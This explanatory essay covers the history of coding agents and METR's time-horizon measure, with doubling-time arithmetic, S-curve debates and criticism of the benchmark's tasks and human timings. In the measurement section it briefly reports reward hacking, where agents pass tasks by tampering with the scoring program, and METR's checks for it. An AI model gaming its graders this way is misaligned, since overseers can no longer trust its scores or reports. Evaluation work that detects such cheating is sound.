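# Forecasting the progress of coding agents, and why startups bet on it

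## Autocomplete, chat, agents and the arithmetic of doubling

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes over many steps to reach a stated goal. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it can write code because code is also text. Coding agents became ordinary commercial products from about 2024. Two simpler tools came before them: autocomplete, which finishes the line a programmer is typing, and chat, which answers questions about code.

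Coding tools went from the first widely used autocomplete to agents in roughly four years. Many startups and AI laboratories now design products for models that nobody has released yet, because they expect the measured ability of coding agents to keep growing exponentially. Judging such a plan requires knowing what the tools do and a little arithmetic about doubling.

### One bug, three kinds of tool

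Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more. A customer who spends exactly 50 dollars is still charged for delivery, because one line of the shop's code checks for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The fix adds a single character, but nearly all the work comes before and after that change. Someone has to reproduce the fault, find the line among perhaps hundreds of files, and then run the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended. If a test fails, they read the error message and try again.

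| Step | Autocomplete | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | person | person | machine |
| Find the faulty line | person | mostly person | machine |
| Work out the correction | shared | machine | machine |
| Put it into the file | machine, when the person presses a key | person | machine |
| Run the tests and read the errors | person | person | machine |
| Try again after a failure | person | both, by turns | machine |
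| Say what the shop should do, and accept the result | person | person | person |

*The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) examines 90 tools and dates the autocomplete era to 2021–2022, the chat era to 2023–2024 and the agent era to 2024–2025. Large products now combine all three.

Tabnine, the earliest tool that Lau and Guo found, was using a language model to complete fragments of code by 2019. Autocomplete became popular after June 2021, when GitHub (2021) released a preview of Copilot, which suggested "whole lines or entire functions" as the programmer typed. The suggestion appeared in grey after the cursor, and the programmer pressed Tab to accept it. In the shop example, a programmer who had already found the bad line would delete it, start retyping the condition and let Copilot finish. Lau and Guo describe the first version as working only from the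 lines around the cursor, so its suggestion would be a guess if the delivery policy was in another file.

Copilot ran on a version of Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way so that people can compare models. They wrote its 164 short programming problems by hand, because Codex had been trained on so much of GitHub that it might already have seen the answers to published ones. They graded the code by running tests on it, since two correct programs can look quite different. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.2% of them at least once.

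Codex could often produce a right answer somewhere among its attempts, but an autocomplete user wants one suggestion and has no test ready to identify the right one. A tool that could run the tests itself and try again would close part of the gap between one attempt and many.

ChatGPT could not run code when OpenAI released it in November 2022, so users had to check its suggestions themselves. In the first sample conversation in the announcement (OpenAI, 2022), a user pastes in code that does not work. ChatGPT asks for more context, then suggests as one possible cause that the code never closes a "channel" (a pipe between two parts of a program), and supplies a line to close it. But the pasted code already had an instruction near the top to close that channel.

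The shop's programmer would have done better, because the bug was easier. They paste in the delivery function, describe the complaint, get back an explanation and a corrected line, copy the line into the file and run the tests. The model now diagnoses the bug, but the programmer has to move the text into the file, which autocomplete used to do. Putting the chat window inside the code editor reduced the copying. CodeRabbit's *A very brief history of AI coding* dates that step to GitHub's Copilot X in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.

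### What makes an agent

The model inside an agent still only produces text. What lets it act is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. (Some companies say "harness" instead.) Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's current coding agent, which is also called Codex, goes round this loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the tools on offer.
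2. The model's reply is either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the reply requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the text so far, and sends the whole lot back to the model.
4. The loop stops when a reply contains no further request.

One user request can set off hundreds of rounds. Each round adds text, and a model can take in only so much at once, so the scaffold has to replace the older text with a summary from time to time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost this way.

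With an agent, the shop's programmer types one sentence, "Customers who spend exactly 50 dollars are paying for delivery, please fix it." The agent searches the files for the delivery rule, writes a small test that places a 50-dollar order, confirms that it fails, changes the line and runs the test again. Anthropic describes a similar real repair in a post about a late-2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The model looked over the project, wrote a script that reproduced the fault, edited the code and reran the script. This took 12 steps, while some other repairs took more than 100.

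That case came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent gets the project as it stood just before a human fixed the bug. Graders then run the tests that came with the human's fix, which the agent never sees. Anthropic points out that a score on such a benchmark measures the model and its scaffold together, and that the same model can do much better or worse in a different scaffold. Scores may therefore rise because of better scaffolds as well as better models.

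Some agents also failed the hidden tests because they stopped too soon, patching the symptom and leaving the cause. Others solved the problem sensibly, but in a way the tests did not expect. Checking the result is among the jobs that stay with the person. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) write in *The Customer Is the Builder* that an agent may reduce the effort of turning a need into software, but someone still has to decide what the software should do. For example, an agent can write code that either gives or denies free delivery on a 55-dollar order with a 10-dollar voucher, but a person has to choose which rule to apply.

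Michael Truell, a co-founder of the code-editor company Cursor, leaves chat out of his list of stages, according to Wallstreetcn's *The "Third Era" of AI Software Development Has Arrived* (2026). His three stages are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that run in the cloud, many at a time and for long periods, while the programmer directs them.

Founders infer from this history that models may within a year or two do whatever people still do by hand, so a product should suit the next model more than the current one. In *Meet the new Cursor*, for example, Truell and Asif say they are building for "fleets of agents" that improve software on their own. The labs have another reason to bet on coding, which Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Much of AI research is programming, so an agent that codes better than the best humans would help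 build its successors.

### Doubling times and yearly growth

A forecast of "within a year or two" depends on a rate of growth. A quantity grows linearly if it increases by the same amount over each equal period, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor. The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. For coding agents, the quantity is usually the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task an agent can finish at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

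If T is the doubling time in days, a year contains 365/T doublings, and the quantity multiplies over the year by

**2^(365/T)**

- With T = 212 days, about seven months, a year holds 1.72 doublings, and 2^1.72 is about 3.3.
- With T = 129 days, a year holds 2.83 doublings, which makes about 7.1.
- With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is easier to count in months: 12/3.6 is 3.33 doublings, or growth of about 10 times a year.

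The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the seven-month figure for software tasks. Malo and colleagues give 129 days for the period since 2023.

Seemingly small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in growth. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. Over two years, a doubling time of 212 days gives growth of about 11 times, 129 days gives about 50 times, and 3.6 months gives about 100 times.

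A founder usually needs the reverse calculation, which gives the time until agents can do what the product requires. Growth by a factor F takes T × log2(F) days, where T is the doubling time in days and log2(F) is the number of doublings in F. If agents can manage one-hour tasks and the product needs them to manage tasks that take a 40-hour week, the required growth is a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings. The wait is a little over three years at 212 days per doubling, just under two years at 129 days, and about 19 months at 3.6 months. A startup with enough money for two years would last long enough in the second and third cases, but not in the first.

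The same formula shows why Fox tells policymakers to watch the slope of the trend more than the latest point on it. If the best model's horizon is 16 hours rather than 12, the difference is 0.4 doublings, which moves every later date by about three months if the doubling time is 212 days. By contrast, an error in the doubling time causes a larger forecast error the further ahead one looks.

### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

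All of this assumes that the growth is exponential and stays so, and a few early measurements cannot establish that. Suppose someone measures the longest task an agent can finish and gets 10 minutes, then measures again seven months later and gets 20. Here are three ways to continue from those two (invented) points, in minutes:

| Months | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 320 |
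|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 14 | 30 | 40 | 39 |
| 21 | 40 | 80 | 71 |
| 28 | 50 | 160 | 119 |
| 42 | 70 | 640 | 229 |
| 56 | 90 | 2,560 | 293 |

Extending the two points as a straight line gives agents that can handle an hour and a half of work after 56 months, while extending them as an exponential gives more than a full working week. These forecasts already differ by a quarter at month 14, so it will be clear fairly soon which one is wrong. The S-curve differs from the exponential by only one minute at month 14, too little for any real measurement to detect.

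An S-curve (also called a sigmoid, or logistic curve) describes growth towards a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post, takes the example of an epidemic: each patient infects others and cases multiply, until most people have had the disease and few remain to catch it. In symbols, if h is the quantity and K the ceiling,

**rate of growth = r × h × (1 − h/K)**

where r is a constant. While h is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the rate is just r × h, which is exponential growth. As h nears K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The curve is steepest halfway up, at its inflection point.

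The early part of a logistic curve contains very little information about its ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted logistic growth to data from only the early and middle stages, and the range of ceilings compatible with the data was extremely wide. Astral Codex Ten grants, with some impatience, that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is technically true. But a founder needs to know when growth will slow, and the slogan doesn't include a date.

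*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reanalyses the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The measurements came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had fitted an exponential to them. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve instead, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025, before the paper was published.

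There are reasons to doubt that date. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR used the horizon's logarithm. Under their method, a 10% miss on a two-hour horizon counts far more than a 10% miss on a two-minute one, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Their curve also has an extra adjustable number, the ceiling, and they acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. Newer models have since exceeded the curve's ceiling. An S-curve can never rise above twice its value at the inflection point, and Fox reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released after the fitted data end. Fox stresses that this figure is noisy, but it is far more than double any horizon measured in June 2025.

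They also suggest, in an argument that does not depend on the date, that AI progress is several S-curves multiplied together, one for each major technique. Larger models trained on more data drove the early growth, and when those gains began to flatten, training models to reason step by step took over. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one flattens. In between, growth slows each time a technique runs out. On this view, progress stays exponential only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

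One can test this version without knowing the ceiling. If the supply of techniques is running out, the doubling time should get longer well before progress stops, as in the last column of the table, where the third doubling is not complete by month 21. Malo and colleagues also give a lengthening doubling time as the evidence that would count against continued growth in what agents can do.

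## How the length of task an agent can finish is measured

A forecast based on doubling needs a measure that can keep doubling, and most benchmark scores can't because they stop at 100%. An agent's time horizon, the length of task it can finish, is measured in hours of human work and has no such limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR measures it, usually at a 50% success rate.

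### Timing people, then running agents

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems that should each take an expert about eight hours. Another 97 come from HCAST, a broader collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are very short. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer), which takes about three seconds. Early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so METR could not have placed them on the chart without these short tasks.

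To find out how long the HCAST tasks take, METR timed professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they did them. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and offered bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of two and a half. For 21 of the tasks, METR had no usable human time, so its researchers estimated one.

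METR used a different rule for RE-Bench, because people doing its tasks try to get the best score they can in the time they have. METR counted each task as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on it.

The agents get the same instructions and tools as the people. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now runs each agent six times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements. A program scores each run, and METR turns the score into a pass or a fail, so an agent that gets most of the way through a research problem usually counts as failing it.

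An agent can also pass without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches, with language models and by hand, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Evaluating one model takes around 1,000 runs and at least a week or two.

### The curve and the 80% horizon

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline for each agent with a logistic curve:

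**P = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))**

Here t is the time a task takes people, and P is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at it. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%, so P is 50% when t equals h. That makes h the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^(−β).

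This curve has the same S shape as growth towards a ceiling, but it describes a single agent across tasks of different lengths, so it is not evidence about whether progress will level off.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so at the 80% horizon t, β(log2 h − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times the 50% horizon must be halved to reach the 80% horizon. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of four hours, or roughly 48 minutes. The table shows the same curve's predictions for this invented agent on five of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe.

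| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four files | 3 seconds | 99.9% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 99% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 94% |
| Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 78% |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours | 35% |

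The gap between the two horizons depends on β. If β were 0.4, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to 22 minutes. The gap is proportionally nearly as wide in METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which are about 12 hours for the 50% horizon and about 1 hour 10 minutes for the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is the more relevant figure for a founder whose customers will tolerate one failure in five.

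Many customers would want a higher success rate than that. At 99% success, the invented agent's horizon is about 70 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

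Some tasks are near-copies of each other, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. METR groups these into families and gives each task less weight the larger its family is. To get error bars, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and runs from its own data and recomputes the horizon each time. The error bars on single models are wide, but the errors are mostly correlated across models. For example, if the suite contains easy eight-hour tasks, every model that can handle tasks of that length will look better. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

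### What a four-hour horizon means

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

The 50% is also an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent several times and keeping the best attempt will therefore help with some tasks, but on many others every attempt will fail.

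The horizon also doesn't measure how much of a person's job an agent can do. Epoch AI, a research institute, asked why agents that could do hour-long tasks had automated so little, when billions of people still write emails that mostly take less than an hour. METR's answer is that most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success, and that its tasks mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

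METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who have the right skills but have never seen the project, such as new hires or freelance contractors. The programmer who wrote the online shop's delivery code might need five minutes to fix the bug that charged for delivery on orders of exactly 50 dollars, while a contractor could spend most of an hour finding the right file and learning how to run the tests. On a few real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If those few issues are typical, a four-hour horizon corresponds to 13 to 48 minutes of a maintainer's work.

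### Tasks that are tidier than real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the best-known criticism of the measure, argues that the benchmark is not designed well enough to justify how much people rely on it, partly because its tasks are unrealistic.

METR largely concedes that its test tasks are less messy than real work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was a novel situation, used up a limited resource or required coordination in real time. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the agents' success rate by roughly 8%, after allowing for the task's length. A horizon measured on tidy tasks will therefore overstate the length of the messier tasks that agents can finish.

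Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half and found that agents had improved about equally on both. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. This is decent evidence that a moderate amount of mess lowers agents' performance without slowing their improvement. The suite had no tasks that score 9 or more for messiness, so it can't show whether the same is true of those.

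Defenders of the graph also point out that METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. In a reply to critics on Transformer, which published the essay, Witkin says that those benchmarks have the same problems and that people guessed many of the human times instead of measuring them. That seems a fair reason not to count the other trends as independent confirmation.

The tasks are also tidy in that they are scored automatically. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real changes to open-source projects, and researchers checked its code with the tests from the human author's version. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole than when a program only runs the tests.

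In November 2026 METR tried some tasks that call for more judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On this evidence, Witkin's objection is strongest for work whose quality no program can check. It is also unclear how much horizons shrink in real workplaces. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that extrapolated METR horizons are 33 to 41 times those that OpenAI and Google found internally.

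### Human times that may be wrong

Witkin also criticizes the human times, as does someone who wrote one of the HCAST tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) points out that METR let people drop tasks when they were getting nowhere, and mostly stopped them at eight hours. Since only successful attempts count, a hard task that two people finished quickly and three abandoned will look short.

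In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) agrees that counting the failures would raise its estimates of how long tasks take. It left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR also points out that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than the people it hired, which would lower the estimates.

METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and for 29% of them it relies on an expert's estimate of how long the task takes a person instead of a measured time. Measured times are scarcest among the longest tasks, which matter most for new models. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of them.

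In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

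If every horizon is too long by the same factor, correcting the error moves the whole line down on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope. An error of 2.3 times equals 1.2 doublings, which delays a forecast date by a little over eight months if the doubling time is 212 days, or by about five months if it is 129, and a startup might not survive the longer delay.

An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes a plausible example, though it can't be tested with the available data. If METR's strongest people tended to take on the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons would actually be growing faster than measured.

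Human times can matter even more under some definitions of the horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one. In the discussion below the piece, the author tests the assumption that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves only from early to late 2026.

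### How much depends on the curve

METR published its own statistical check in March 2026, prompted by a mistake in its fitting procedure. Until then, the procedure had included regularization, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A model's results on easy tasks hold the left end of the curve in place, so for a strong model a flatter curve crosses the 50% line further to the right. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while their 80% horizons generally rose.

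In explaining the correction, METR described other choices that an analyst could reasonably have made differently. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raise the 80% horizons. The clearest example is the treatment of easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person under 15 minutes, and those failures flatten the fitted logistic curve. When METR counted all of these tasks as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its score on the tasks, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

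This measure can fall when performance improves, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact number. METR fitted the Opus 4.6 data in about a dozen other ways, and the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5.

Errors in the task lengths add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because somebody overestimated them, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR's correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but is very uncertain. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons, so making only one of these two adjustments would be misleading.

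METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of error than any of these choices. For example, leaving out the few public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in some simple checks. The drop comes almost entirely from the RE-Bench problems, in which the goal is to make a program perform as well as possible. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work, and the suite has so few long tasks that being good at one kind is enough to add hours to the measured horizon.

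### Whether equal steps are equal

METR's chart shows an increase from 3 minutes to 30 as the same size as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are a factor of 10. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that the first increase was much easier. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with human time, rather than assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

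The curve relating a task's difficulty for a model to the time it takes a person was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A task in METR's suite that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes two minutes, so a small improvement could extend the length of task a model can finish from 2 minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard curves did, on all 12 of the scores they used.

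This matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which have been out of date for some time. The range from 30 minutes to 30 hours, which a founder's forecasts now cover, looks much more regular. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should stay on the same line, which could flatten or steepen again there. Outside software, the link between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is can be weak, and they note that METR found this for tasks about understanding videos.

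A more philosophical objection is that capability has no natural unit. One person can weigh twice as much as another, but it isn't clear what being twice as capable would mean. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, and a small increase in score could reflect a large or trivial gain in ability. If so, the claim that "AI ability is growing exponentially" depends partly on the choice of scale. Minutes are a natural unit, but they measure the length of tasks, and using them to measure ability requires assuming that each doubling of task length demands the same amount of extra ability.

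Nguyen and Fithian's results partly answer this objection. Besides time horizons, they estimated an ability score for each model, defined so that each one-point increase multiplies the odds of success on any given task by the same factor. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's time horizons. The straight line on METR's chart therefore means that the best model's odds of succeeding at a given software task have been rising by a roughly constant factor each year.

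The objection still counts against sweeping claims, such as that AI is becoming ten times more intelligent each year, but it matters less for the startup's calculation. A founder who wants to know when agents will manage a 40-hour task needs the predicted success rates to be accurate, and can check them without a unit of intelligence.

### Tasks too long to measure

Those checks are getting harder to make. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite of 228 tasks. The longest task takes about 30 hours, so once a model passes most of the long ones, too few remain to show the length at which its success rate falls. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, puts more weight on the fact that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software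 tasks that should take people more than eight hours.

Adding longer tasks, as METR did in November 2026, may not be enough, because very long tasks are usually easier to divide than short ones. METR doesn't count work that splits trivially into independent pieces as one long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. But people normally divide a month-long project among several colleagues, and Cotra suspects that most such projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks at most.

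If every large project could be fully split into smaller tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work could take on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Its horizon would then jump from weeks to years without a similar increase in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that easily divided work wouldn't count as long.

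*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that most human tasks of 16 hours or more are not self-contained, so even an accurate horizon would become less informative about real-world effects. It lists possible replacements, including AI judges calibrated to estimate task difficulty, which would remove the need to time people. Many of these measures would not be in human hours, though, so a founder could no longer put the length of a job into the doubling formula to predict when an agent could finish it.

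## Measured doubling times from 2025 to November 2026

Between March 2025 and November 2026, METR published three rounds of time horizons, in which the headline doubling time fell from seven months to a little over four, and then to 3.6. Progress probably did speed up, but these figures alone don't prove that it sped up twice. METR changed its tasks between rounds and the three figures cover different years, and either of those can shorten a doubling time without any model getting better.

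### Seven months, and hints of something faster

The first figure, an average doubling time of 212 days, covers the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date) to these horizons, but an exponential matched them much better than either.

An average over six years doesn't show whether the pace changed near the end. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025 just after OpenAI released GPT-5, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 so far. The post still describes 2025 as mildly disappointing. Labs had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards whatever scores well. An eight-hour horizon by that summer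 had seemed possible, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

The previous models were not far behind. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released that April. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 raised the record from 20 minutes to 25. Someone looking only at those few months could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

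### The same models on new tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and called the new estimates Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The suite gained 17 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, though METR had still timed people on only a few tasks of that length.

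Switching to the new tasks raised o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 121, and GPT-5's from 138 to 214. OpenAI released the two models a little under four months apart, so the increase from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of about 200 days on the old tasks and about 137 days on the new ones.

METR's estimates for older models moved the other way, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend from 2023 to 2025 steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The two lists of models mostly overlap, so this speed-up of about a fifth came from the change in the task suite. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that the suite now measures a slightly different quantity. It considers the new suite better, which seems right, since METR removed faulty tasks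 and more than doubled the number of long ones.

METR had also switched to running the agents with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. That might have explained the change, so METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old software and Inspect. The results were nearly identical (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example).

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and a single line through all the years averages slow early growth with fast recent growth. The points now fit that line slightly less well, as they would if the trend had bent upwards.

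| Published | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
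| November 2026 | recent models, longer tasks | 3.6 months, about 110 days | 10 times |

The measured doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the choice of tasks. A founder who needs agents to go from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks would wait a little over three years if the doubling time is 212 days, and about 16 months if it is 89 days. The 89-day figure uses the shortest period of data, and METR published no error bars for it, so it is a poor basis for a plan that fails if growth is any slower.

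### Horizons model by model

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected the fitting mistake that had inflated estimates of recent models' 50% horizons. The third column below gives METR's January estimates, made before the correction, with their intervals. The fourth gives later, rounded figures, mostly from Timothy Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Year | January 2026 estimate (interval) | Later figure |
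|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | not measured again | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | not measured again | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour (32 minutes to 1 h 46) | – |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 h 1 (1 h 14 to 3 h 21) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1 h 41 (58 minutes to 2 h 50) | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 (1 h 57 to 8 h) | 3 hours |
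| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 (2 h 50 to 12 h 9) | about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | – | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | – | about a work week, on the November tasks |

Two rows of the table give a rough check on the published rates. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew 180-fold, from 4 minutes to 12 hours. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months (about 140 days), which is close to METR's 131 days.

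Comparisons between neighbouring rows are less reliable. For instance, the intervals for o3 and Claude Opus 4 overlap almost completely, so the table doesn't establish which model was better.

### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

A benchmark saturates when its tasks become too easy to tell the best models apart. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher.

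METR's suite saturates differently because a time horizon has no maximum. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data rule out a short horizon but hardly rule out a very long one, so the interval's upper bound becomes much higher.

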